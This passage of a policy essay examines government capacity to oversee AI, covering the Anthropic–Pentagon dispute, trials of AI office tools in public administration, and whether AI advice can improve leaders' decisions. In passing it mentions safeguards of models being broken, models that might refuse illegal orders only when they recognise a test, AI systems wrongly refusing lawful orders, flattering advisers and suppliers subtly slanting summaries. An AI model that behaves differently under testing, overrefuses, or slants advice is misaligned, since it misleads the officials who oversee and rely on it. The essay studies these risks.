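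Nobody can measure how wide the corridor is, so a minister cannot use the theory to judge whether a particular office goes too far. The theory is more useful for distinguishing between kinds of capacity. Testing a company's models gives a government little new power over its citizens, while watching every camera gives it a great deal. Keeping the state weak is also risky if private groups are becoming stronger. Winter and Bullock draw a similar distinction between kinds of capacity. They left out any expansion of emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry, because a government could abuse them.

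### Anthropic and the Department of War

They wrote during a real dispute that showed how this could happen. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, ordered officials to put the term "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

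The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. In March he formalized the designation under two laws, and his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

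The Pentagon presents the dispute as a question of who decides how the technology is used. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led them, thought the government should have the final say, not individual companies. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Michael called the idea that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans "crazy". The department also feared that a restricted model might stop working in the middle of an operation.

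Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It considers the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it a punishment for its views on safety, and says it has lost billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down Trump's government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of the two designations. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it a fair process, according to news reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026).

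On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". He and Judge Neomi Rao rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to the rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain but may not stop contractors from working with Anthropic on other things.

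Winter and Bullock think the government appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They also recognise that in a real emergency many people would want the government to be able to remove a dangerous AI system from military suppliers quickly. A law that allows quick removal can easily allow this kind of abuse as well.

The government did not need expertise in AI to blacklist Anthropic, so keeping the Commerce Department's testing centre small did nothing to protect the company. Better testing might have helped, because experts could have checked whether Claude's restrictions would interrupt an operation. But technical capacity makes government action better informed whatever the motive, so a thorough test report could also help a vindictive government defend its decision in court.

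### Restraining a capable state

Winter and Bullock rely first on oversight by elected politicians, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. The White House can restrain an overzealous agency, but it did not help Anthropic because the president had ordered the government-wide ban, so only Congress was left. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reports that on the day Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand, campaign groups asked congressional leaders to summon him to testify. They wrote that Americans should not need a private company as the last defence of their rights. In July the Congressional Research Service listed several options for Congress in such disputes, MeriTalk reported, but so far the limits on the Pentagon have come from the courts.

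Congress would be a better check if it did not have to start an investigation each time. A law could require the Pentagon to send its evidence to the intelligence and armed services committees within days of blacklisting an American AI company, and could end the blacklisting after 90 days unless a court approved it. The government could still act fast in an emergency, but it would have to defend its decision soon afterwards.

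Contracts offer less protection. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks failed, and says it secured limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But according to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI's stated remedy if the government broke the terms was to end the contract. A company that ended its contract during a war could expect the government to call it a supply-chain risk too.

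Winter and Bullock's most unusual safeguard is "law-following AI". Governments would develop tests of how reliably an AI system refuses illegal orders, and legislatures would forbid officials to use systems that do badly on these tests. This addresses the fear that AI agents will replace officials who might have refused such orders.

A law-following AI system protects only against uses that the law forbids. The Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses", and such a system could comply with any surveillance or weapon that the law permits. Anthropic's limits were stricter. Legality is also often unclear. Even after months of argument, two federal courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic, and an AI system would have only seconds to judge an order.

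Systems could also refuse lawful orders, which is close to what worried Katsas. Suppose officials give a system a million orders, of which 100 are unlawful. The system refuses 95 of the unlawful orders but also 1 percent of the lawful ones, or 9,999 orders. Fewer than one refusal in a hundred would then be correct, and officials would soon learn to override them all. If the system wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, about half of its refusals would be correct. The safeguard would work best if systems refused only plainly illegal orders, such as firing on protesters who threaten nobody, and sent doubtful ones to a human lawyer outside the chain of command. It would also need testers who can tell whether a model refuses illegal orders only when they look like tests, so this protection against a capable state requires technical capacity too.

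### If a crisis comes first

The different positions lead to different predictions about a government that meets an AI crisis unprepared.

| Position | Likely result | Preferred preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Radical optionality | Panic leads to harsh, clumsy rules that hurt companies without protecting the public | Experts, information and flexible powers |
| Permissionless innovation | Officials overreact, and do more damage the more power they have | Existing law, with few new powers |
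| Licensing or a halt | The government may be unable to undo the harm, however it reacts | Approval before release, or no development |
| Narrow corridor | Leaders seize powers that they later keep, or private groups take over what the state cannot do | Stronger government with stronger limits on it |

The American government's ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a small crisis of this kind. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only days after their release. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from everyone. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that Amazon's security researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use it to find software flaws. The government had not yet finished its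 framework for vetting models.

Each side can cite this case as support. Winter and Bullock expected an unprepared government to be heavy-handed, and the rule, though aimed at foreigners, also cut off American customers. A libertarian can point out that a private company found the weakness, and that the government's reaction disrupted far more people than any known attack. Supporters of licensing can say that testing before release might have found the weakness first. But AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it tested, so a licence that required unbreakable safeguards would have blocked every frontier model.

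Under the corridor theory, the way the ban ended on 30 June matters. Fable 5 became widely available again, but only American organisations approved by the government could use Mythos 5. The government had gained a say over who could buy Anthropic's best product, without a new law and before it had finished deciding how to judge such models. With enough testers, it could have repeated Amazon's attack within days and asked Anthropic to fix the weakness. It would then have had less reason to withdraw both models or to start choosing the company's customers.

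## Do AI tools make governments more capable?

A government that cannot hire enough experts might get more work out of the ones it has by giving them AI tools. The tools could save officials time on ordinary office work. They could do part of the oversight itself, such as reading companies' reports, testing models and spotting violations. They could also advise on decisions. Most trials so far have measured time saved, usually by asking officials to estimate it.

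### One assistant, two British verdicts

In autumn 2024 the British government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. Near the end of the three-month trial, which had no comparison group, 7,115 of them answered a survey. The Government Digital Service concluded in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that respondents saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Staff picked a range, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and analysts used the midpoint of each range, counting the top one as 60 minutes. Over a year this comes to 13 working days, which the government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, rounded down to nearly two working weeks.

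The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied its own 1,000 licences more closely. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found no evidence that saved time had led to higher productivity. About 300 staff kept a diary for a week, noting how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If a user threw away Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was there, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. This cut the average saving on data analysis from two hours per task to about 36 minutes, and turned a saving of an hour and a half on generating an image into a loss of half an hour.

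The two studies found similar time savings, despite their different conclusions. Multiplying the department's adjusted saving for each kind of task by the number of times staff recorded it gives about 610 hours, or two hours that week for each person who kept a diary. That is roughly 24 minutes a working day, close to the 26 minutes in the Government Digital Service's study. The Government Digital Service treated the time saved as a benefit in itself. The department also asked colleagues without Copilot whether they had seen productivity improve, and they had not.

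But only six such colleagues took part, and the department says productivity was not a key aim of its evaluation, so the failure to find a gain is weak evidence that there was none. The evaluation's adjustment is also harsh, because it gives no value to notes of meetings that nobody would otherwise have recorded.

The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without.

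| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Quality with (out of 5) | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1 | 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each average comes from a handful of people at most, so the exact times mean little. The Excel result is still a reason to treat the diaries with caution, because diarists believed Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the people observed were slower with it and did worse work.

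### From saved time to better output

Saving an official an hour increases output only if the official spends it on more work and nothing else delays that work. Some of the department's staff told interviewers that they spent the time on policy and strategy, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. Approval times can matter even more. If a briefing takes ten hours to write and managers then take six working weeks to approve it, an assistant that saves three hours of writing shortens the process by little more than 1 percent.

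*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes a similar result at private companies, from a study of Copilot among 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. The workers spent 31 percent less time on email and finished documents 5 to 25 percent faster, but the total number of documents did not change. The study did not report the documents' quality.

*Evaluation findings* reports that in Australia's government-wide trial of Copilot, staff had to verify and edit the output, which used up some of the time the tool saved. In one survey there, 61 percent of managers could not confidently recognise Copilot's work. An official who skips the checking may therefore report a large time saving while leaving the work to a manager who doesn't know the output needs checking.

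Enthusiasts can also distort the results. More than 1,000 British government technologists tried AI coding assistants and reported saving 56 minutes a day (Markson, 2025, *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*), but the official report on the trial warned of optimism bias. A trial of AVA, an AI assistant for policy research, shows how this bias can arise. People who came back to AVA for several sessions reported saving about two to three more hours a week than others. But *Learning from AVA* (2026) found no significant difference between everyone invited to use it and a group on a waiting list. People who return to a tool are probably those who get the most out of AI anyway. People on the waiting list could presumably use other AI tools, so the trial shows only that AVA added little to what people already had.

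Records of completed work are better evidence than estimates of time saved. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports on two Brazilian government offices whose staff took the same course in using free AI tools. One office cut its average processing time from 17.9 days to 14.7, and the other from 34 days to 17, with no drop in documentation per case. Neither office had a comparison group, so the training, a change in the caseload or attention from managers could account for some of the improvement. Still, both offices did process cases faster, and the British trials of Copilot did not establish a similar gain.

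The largest British success so far may be Justice Transcribe, which writes up meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. The ministry that built it gave it to all probation officers in England and Wales in early 2026. *Productivity improvement*, a case study by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, presents it as an example for other public bodies. Scottish Legal News' *England* gives a forecast saving of 450,000 staff hours a year. The tool summarised more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and July 2026, which would save 200,000 hours at the assumed ten minutes each. Reaching 450,000 at the same saving per meeting would take 2.7 million meetings a year. Officers also say that their notes are better and that they engage more with the people they supervise, which could matter more than the hours saved.

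### Reading reports for a regulator

A trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises insurers as well as banks, comes closer to the work of overseeing AI companies. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, tested 143 of the bank's staff without AI, then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some answered questions about an insurer's published financial report, and others analysed a large insurance dataset. The graders did not know who had used AI.

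On the reports, staff with AI scored 17 percent higher and took an average of 33 minutes instead of 50. Adjusting for people's backgrounds and earlier test scores put the gain in quality at about 12 percent by one method and 18 percent by another. On the data task, staff with AI scored 12 percent lower and saved no significant time. The British department had seen the same pattern in its 11 observed sessions, so either result is less likely to be due to chance.

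In the reports task, GPT-4o helped staff most when the answer was in one part of the report. When a good answer required information from throughout the document, staff using it did worse than staff without it. This weakness may matter more for AI oversight than the average gain, because regulators have to connect distant parts of a developer's safety report. For example, a company might promise a test on page 10 and quietly narrow it on page 90. If the tool finds the promise but misses the change, the official will finish sooner but think she is better informed than she is.

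Models have improved enormously since the Irish trial, and repeating it might well show gains on both tasks. Governments struggle to evaluate AI tools as fast as the models improve. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates an AI tool that the trade department built for itself and tested until March 2025. It came out 18 months after testing ended, by which time the government had replaced the department.

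Some testing of AI models is already automated. For example, AISI's team used an algorithm to get past a chatbot's safeguards. But a government can't learn from that success how much better automated testers are than people, or what automated testers miss.

Researchers have suggested using AI to spot violations, but evidence that it works is limited. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describes how American officials could use AI to monitor compliance with export controls and scan markets for manipulation. A regulator could test such a tool by hiding known faults in old company reports, then counting the faults it finds and the false alarms it raises. Without known faults, the regulator couldn't tell how many violations the tool had missed.

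### Advice without an answer key

The Irish researchers could score the data task because they knew the right answers. When a minister chooses between two safety rules, there is no known right answer to check against, and it may take years to see which rule was better. Trials of AI advice have therefore tended to measure whether officials find it useful. In the cross-government trial, policy staff said that Copilot struggled with nuance and conflicting sources. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* also found it helpful for basic administration but of limited value for complex work.

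Even a summary involves judgment. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge used AI to read 63 United Nations texts in four ways. Officials' options range from pasting a document into a chat window to using a script to send a whole archive through a commercial model. The researchers found no technical criterion for choosing among these options. An official who picks the fastest is therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, which evidence the minister will see.

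Some government decisions about people now start from an AI summary. Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the service's caseworkers read an AI summary of the evidence in about 1,200 cases a month, and that the service has published no accuracy figure. If the summary left out a decisive fact in 1 percent of cases, about 12 people a month would be affected. Caseworkers can still read the full file, but they have little reason to when the summary looks good, even though it may be missing something important. To check whether the summaries mislead caseworkers, the service could have staff decide a sample of cases both with and without them.

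### The adoption gap

Forethought worries most that the US government will use too little AI. Agencies have sensitive data scattered across old, incompatible systems, and some of it is still on paper. Officials gain little if an experiment succeeds and risk blame if it fails. Legal requirements add work, and buying and hiring are slow. Unlike companies, agencies don't risk losing customers to a competitor if they are slow to adopt AI.

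The paper's evidence dates from early 2025. Private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies lagged furthest. But between 2023 and 2024, civilian agencies more than doubled the number of AI uses they disclosed.

Forethought also cited surveys in which public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans. But other survey data from the same period suggest that public-sector employers lagged further behind than individual officials did. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) report that 70 percent of the 950 American public workers they surveyed in March 2025 had used generative AI in their jobs, while only 32 percent said that their organisation had adopted AI. In the EU, the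 figures were 65 and 19 percent.

The survey recruited people online, where keen users of technology are probably overrepresented. Its results also reflect state governments more than the federal government, since 45 percent of the American respondents worked for a state government, 33 percent for a local one and 19 percent for the federal government. Many were in education. Federal use of AI has presumably grown since, at least in the military, which signed contracts with four frontier developers a few months later.

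Across all regions surveyed, 79 percent of users said AI made them more productive, but only 29 percent said it had raised what was expected of them. The gains may have been small, or managers may not have known about them because staff had started using the tools on their own.

Unofficial use of AI tools is riskier in an AI regulator than in most offices. An official at the EU AI Office who pasted one developer's confidential safety report into another developer's chatbot could give trade secrets to a competitor.

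Forethought expects the gap to widen. Suppose companies use the newest models and an agency uses models a year older. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the companies' models can now finish tasks about ten times as long as the agency's can, 27 hours compared with 2.7. A year later, the figures would be 270 and 27. The difference in hours would grow tenfold, but the ratio would stay the same, and the agency's tools could finish tasks ten times as long as before. The agency would fall further behind in relative terms only if its delay lengthened.

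Governments could fall behind companies in using AI, because companies that use it well earn money and experience that help them adopt the next tool, and some get new models before anyone else. How much this matters depends on the task. If applications stay the same length, an agency can read them more easily as its tools improve, no matter how good other organizations' tools are. But supervising a company's newest AI agents with year-old software might get harder.

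The most original part of Forethought's argument is that delaying AI adoption can make it riskier. A government that adopts AI gradually can test each use, train its staff and build some of its own tools. One that delays will face growing pressure to automate, until a conspicuous failure or a new administration makes adoption urgent and agencies cut corners on security and testing. By then, fewer companies may supply the best systems, leaving the government with less bargaining power. The systems will also act more independently, so installing them without careful tests will be more dangerous.

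Nobody has measured how likely such a rush is, and the alarms of 2026 mostly led governments to restrict models instead of installing them. But the Pentagon showed that it could change suppliers quickly when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. Waiting also has advantages. If the British and Irish results are right, an office that rebuilt its data analysis around the assistants of 2024 would have made that analysis slower and worse. Forethought accepts that governments can adopt AI too fast as well as too slowly, and it favours measures that help with both problems, such as hiring technical staff and putting government data in order. These measures would be useful even without a crisis, and would make a rush during one less dangerous.

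### Buying from companies under scrutiny

Microsoft, which supplied the 20,000 Copilot licences in Britain, has also agreed to let the American testing centre examine its models. Both British trials used Microsoft's dashboard to measure how often staff used Copilot. Those figures may be accurate, and the estimates of time saved came from staff, but a government that needs a supplier's data to judge the supplier's product is already somewhat dependent on that supplier. Forethought fears that AI companies could use such dependence to evade oversight or influence policy. Even the Pentagon, which was determined to drop Anthropic, expected to need months to remove the company's products.

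A supplier could also influence the advice itself. Suppose officials use a developer's model to summarise 1,000 responses to a consultation on rules for AI developers. The summary could make the industry's objections sound slightly more reasonable than the rest without saying anything false, and an official who had not read the responses could not tell. The bias might come from the training data without anyone at the company intending it. To check for it, officials could read a random sample of the responses themselves and compare summaries from competing companies' models, although those companies may share an interest in lighter rules.

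Reading the sample requires people who can still do the work without AI. In the Irish trial, the weaker half of the staff gained most from AI on the reports task, with their average score rising from 1.38 without it to 2.12 with it. This improves the work now, but it could cause problems in ten years if those staff never learn to read a report closely and then have to supervise others who haven't learned either. The FAA's engineers similarly lost touch with aircraft design. The trials were too short to show whether officials lose skills or fail to gain them.

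Cutting staff in expectation of savings from AI tools would make the problem worse. By July 2026 the British trade department faced criticism in Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) over an "AI-enabled" restructure. The department's own evaluators had not shown that Copilot raised productivity.

Officials may also become too attached to their AI tools to restrict them. In the cross-government trial, 82 percent of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. A regulator that ordered a model off the market might then be taking away a tool its own staff like using. But liking a tool is weak evidence that someone would overlook its dangers. Forethought's related concern, that everyday use makes officials less alert to the risks of AI, is plausible but also untested. Daily use could just as well teach them how often the tools go wrong. In the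 trade department, 22 percent of diarists had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact.

### When everyone else has AI

AI can also make an office less capable, even if the office itself doesn't change, by helping people send it more work than it can handle. Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints, applications or incident notices a month and can handle only that many. If AI makes them easier to write and the number rises to 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a month. After a year, 6,000 cases are waiting, which is six months' work.

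Suppose the office adopts AI too. If reading takes half the time spent on each case, and AI cuts reading time by 34 percent, as it did in Ireland, the time per case falls by 17 percent. The office can then handle about 1,205 cases a month. The backlog still grows by 295 a month and reaches roughly 3,500 after a year. To keep up, the office would have to cut the time per case by a third, so it would also need to speed up the decisions that follow the reading.

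An agency could instead limit how much people send it. A regulator can cap the length of a company's answers, which would stop a developer from overwhelming the AI Office's small safety team with a thousand pages of AI-generated text. Limits are harder to justify for complaints from citizens, who may have a legal right to complain, and for reports of dangerous incidents, because a limit could exclude an important report.

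The example assumes that AI tools help the office read faster, because the trials provide evidence that they speed up reading, drafting and note-taking. None of the trials measured whether a regulator caught more violations or a government made better decisions.

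## Must governments become serious before AI tools can improve their decisions?

Besides speeding up a government's reading, an AI adviser could in principle tell ministers which risks they underrate and which choices they will regret. The main objection is that leaders already get good advice from people and often ignore it, because they are not serious enough about the problem to pay for a solution or act on bad news. If so, a better adviser will achieve little until governments become serious.

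### Signs of seriousness

The objection is empty if "serious" just means "acts on good advice", because unserious governments then ignore good advice by definition. Seriousness has to be judged by signs that outsiders can check before a government starts using AI advice, and the easiest to count are money and staff. By that measure, Britain takes AI testing far more seriously than the United States does, unless the NSA is secretly spending a great deal on it.

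A government's record of acting on unwelcome advice from people is better evidence, but it takes longer to check. An outsider could list the recommendations from official reviews that would cost money or anger someone powerful, then count how many the government had carried out two years later. Australia has accepted everything its Medicare review recommended, but nobody can count those recommendations as carried out until it has passed a law and hired testers. The same check works for promises, and in Britain, Labour has yet to keep its 2024 pledge to regulate the most powerful AI models.

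A government can show some of these signs and not others. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic's best models off the market, which took some political nerve, while the government's own testing centre remained tiny. A government can also be serious about one danger and careless about another. Because a government becomes serious by degrees, the dispute about what must come first is about how serious it must be before AI tools can help.

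### The case for will first

The argument mostly turns up in short objections to more hopeful essays. In full, it goes like this:

1. Advice changes a decision only if someone with power over the decision hears it and then acts on it.
2. Leaders already have human experts whose advice is good enough to act on.
3. Leaders often ignore them, because acting would cost money, anger allies or disturb a routine.
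4. Those reasons remain when the advice comes from a machine.
5. The limit is therefore will, and better advice will change little until leaders have more of it.

The closest match to this conclusion is a reader's comment on *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, an essay by Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. The reader points out that organisations need no new technology to ask their leaders to attach probabilities to simple forecasts, yet making this a habit at the top is very hard. The reader concludes that the main obstacle is political and bureaucratic, and that someone first has to get the organisation to care about good governance. An opinion article in Computer Weekly makes a related point, though more about organisation than will, that three decades of digital projects in Britain fell short partly because governments kept their old structures.

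Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI in Government*, also suggest that a leader who does not want advice may use AI to justify a decision already made. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" and planned to use it to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Its backers had decided to deregulate before the tool analyzed any rules. Schneier and Sanders still think AI can be useful without waiting for leaders to improve. Ireland once used people to clean up its old laws without a partisan aim, and they think AI would suit that sort of work under an administration that wanted it done fairly.

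Step 2 is easy to doubt for AI, because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and how soon the danger will come. A minister who does nothing after hearing opposite advice from two professors hasn't really ignored the experts. Gooen doubts the evidence for step 3. He thinks the best-run organisations are good at spotting methods that help them, and that putting numbers on forecasts may not help much at the top. If so, leaders have rejected a mediocre tool and might still adopt a good one.

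### Advice that is harder to ignore

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could change society, disputes step 4. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, an interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he makes a large assumption that tests of AI models, and methods for reading their internal workings, have become good enough to show which models give honest advice and have better judgment than any human. He then considers how the COVID-19 pandemic would have gone if everyone had had such advisers.

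With AI advice, local officials in Wuhan would have learned at once that they should warn the national leadership, and hiding the outbreak after such advice would have ended their careers. European governments that haggled over vaccine prices would have known that they were losing $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. President Trump, who wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, would have received advice to start challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. He would also have received a list of the delays in his way, including commissions that stopped work for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier.

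The example of Trump is the most useful for this dispute because it does not require a leader to be serious about public health. He wanted to win re-election, and a fast vaccine would have served both him and the public. An adviser can help a self-interested leader wherever that leader's interests overlap with the public's. They overlap less in AI oversight, where a successor may get most of the benefit.

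Shulman also thinks that trusted advice would change what leaders are willing to do. Politicians who pay early for a vaccine fear embarrassment if it fails more than they value the credit if it works. If they could cite an adviser that everyone trusts, they could pass on some of the blame. If they went against its public advice and things went wrong, voters would judge them much more harshly. The interview's introduction compares this with journalism, where inventing an interview gets a journalist fired but selective reporting usually doesn't, because people don't agree on what counts as too selective. Reliable AI advice might provide a clear standard for judging ministers.

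If this worked, better advice would itself create the political will to act, and step 4 would be false. But it would work only if voters on both sides trusted the same answers. Shulman expects honest models built by rival camps to agree. He imagines even Grok, from Musk's company, telling conservatives that vaccine scepticism was killing their voters. The deregulation tool gives reason for doubt, because the people who built it had a result in mind. Shulman also describes how a dictatorship could train AI to make officials more loyal, until the country's leaders believed the propaganda themselves.

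In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues that the main problem is what leaders believe. Almost no powerful person wants AI to take over from humans, so he thinks most of the risk of a takeover comes from "unforced errors". He would more than halve his estimate of that risk if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. On this view, a leader who understood the danger would become serious without further persuasion. Finnveden also thinks people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear enough. But people with poor methods of finding things out can't easily tell which new methods are better, so their judgment tends to stay bad.

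*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an 80,000 Hours career guide by Zershaaneh Qureshi that favours AI decision-making tools, accepts that people sometimes know about a problem and still fail to act or to agree on a response. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* tries to address the failure to agree. Two governments may both fear a race to build superhuman AI but race anyway, because each expects the other to. If both consult AI advisers whose reasoning they trust, each knows that the other has heard the same warning, and Goldhaber hopes this would lead them to cooperate. Shared advice would prevent wars and races that start from a misunderstanding, but a government that expected to gain by cheating could still cheat, so the two would also need a way to check on each other. Goldhaber expects the advisers to help design one.

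Gooen would use AI to watch leaders as well as advise them. Heavily restricted systems could scan officials' messages for signs of bribery or deceit and pass serious cases to human overseers. He imagines organisations that are honest 99.99 percent of the time, and a regulator that requires companies to meet such standards before building more powerful AI. The companies would then have a reason to invent better oversight tools, which regulators could adopt and use to set the next standard.

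That cycle can't start without a government serious enough to set the initial standard, and Gooen calls this route perhaps very unlikely. There may not be much demand for the tools either. Another reader of his essay, who was building something similar, tried to sell it to executives as a way to keep the managers below them in line, and found little interest. One start-up is weak evidence, but executives would presumably be even less keen to buy a tool that monitored them. Another objection is that politicians need to be able to tell small lies when they broker a compromise, and an AI that exposed one at the wrong moment could wreck a treaty.

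### Tools in other hands

Voters, journalists and legislators can use AI tools without a minister's permission, and they could make it politically harder for the minister to do nothing. This weakens the argument that governments must become serious first, which assumes that leaders have to want the advice.

Goldhaber describes an ambitious version, which he calls a preference cascade. Everyone has a trusted adviser, and most people learn from theirs that an uncontrolled race to superhuman AI would hurt them. They also know that others have reached the same conclusion, because almost everyone else has an equally good adviser. People who had kept quiet because they thought they were alone now speak up. Goldhaber thinks this shared knowledge would be stronger than any poll or petition. He also lists ways it could go wrong, including advisers that flatter their users and AI companies that quietly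 play down the dangers of their products.

AI tools could help in modest ways without superhuman judgment. A reporter could use AI to compare a developer's published safety promises with two years of its test reports, and check the mismatches by hand. A legislator with a staff of three could use it to prepare questions for a hearing that would once have needed a committee's staff. A voter could ask it which candidate had voted to fund testing, though this helps only if the voter cares, and AI policy has rarely decided how Americans vote. Journalists and legislators are probably the more promising users, because one article or hearing can force a minister to answer. Lobbyists will have the same tools, but they could already pay people to do this work, so they may gain less.

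### What Brazilian mayors did with evidence

Experiments on how officials use evidence from people offer some guide to how they might treat advice from AI. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with Brazilian municipalities, whose mayors have considerable personal power over local policy.

In one experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn what a real trial had found. On average they gave up the equivalent of about $36. After seeing the result, they moved their guesses roughly a third of the way towards it, and they gave more weight to large trials than to small ones. About a quarter did not change their estimate. On average, the officials did not discount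 bad news or results that went against their earlier views.

Another experiment tested whether evidence changed what governments did. Researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention in late 2016 to a 45-minute session on studies showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes bring in more money. About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. About 32 percent of municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points.

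For every 100 mayors invited, then, 38 came and about four adopted reminders because they were invited. If the mayors who came would otherwise have behaved like the uninvited group, 68 of every 100 who came would not have used reminders without the session. The session led about ten of those 68, or roughly one in seven, to adopt them.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that advice changes nothing until leaders become serious. The mayors had not been selected for seriousness, yet a short talk probably changed what some of them did. But about six in seven of the mayors it could have influenced did nothing, although the policy was cheap, uncontroversial and likely to raise money they wanted.

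Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may have worked by drawing attention to tax collection, or that a recommendation without any studies might have worked as well. This hardly matters for an AI adviser, which could supply the reminder, the recommendation and the studies together.

### What American cities did with their own results

Unlike the mayors, who heard about other people's research, the cities studied in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) had produced their own. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a request to pay an overdue fine. City staff helped to design the messages and had dealt with any political obstacles beforehand. From 2021 the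 researchers asked every department whether it was using the new wording.

Only 20 of the 73 trials (27 percent) led to lasting use of the new message. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted the message after 30 percent of the trials in which it had a statistically significant benefit, and after 25 percent of those in which it seemed to do worse than the old approach.

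The best predictor was whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial.

| | Trials | Adopted | Possible improvement | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message | 21 | 67% | 3.24 points | 2.31 points |
| Message was new | 52 | 12% | 2.48 points | 0.32 points |
| All trials | 73 | 27% | 2.70 points | 0.89 points |

The improvements are measured in percentage points of whatever the message was meant to increase, such as the share of people who paid. Researchers and staff of such teams had predicted a gap in adoption of 11 points between existing and new messages, but the real gap was 55. The gap was just as wide for emails and other online messages, so postage does not explain it. The problem with new messages was that nobody had the job of sending them after the trial, so the city stopped sending anything. Evidence seems to have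 mattered much more where a routine already existed. There, cities adopted 90 percent of the changes that had produced statistically significant improvements, compared with 45 percent of the rest.

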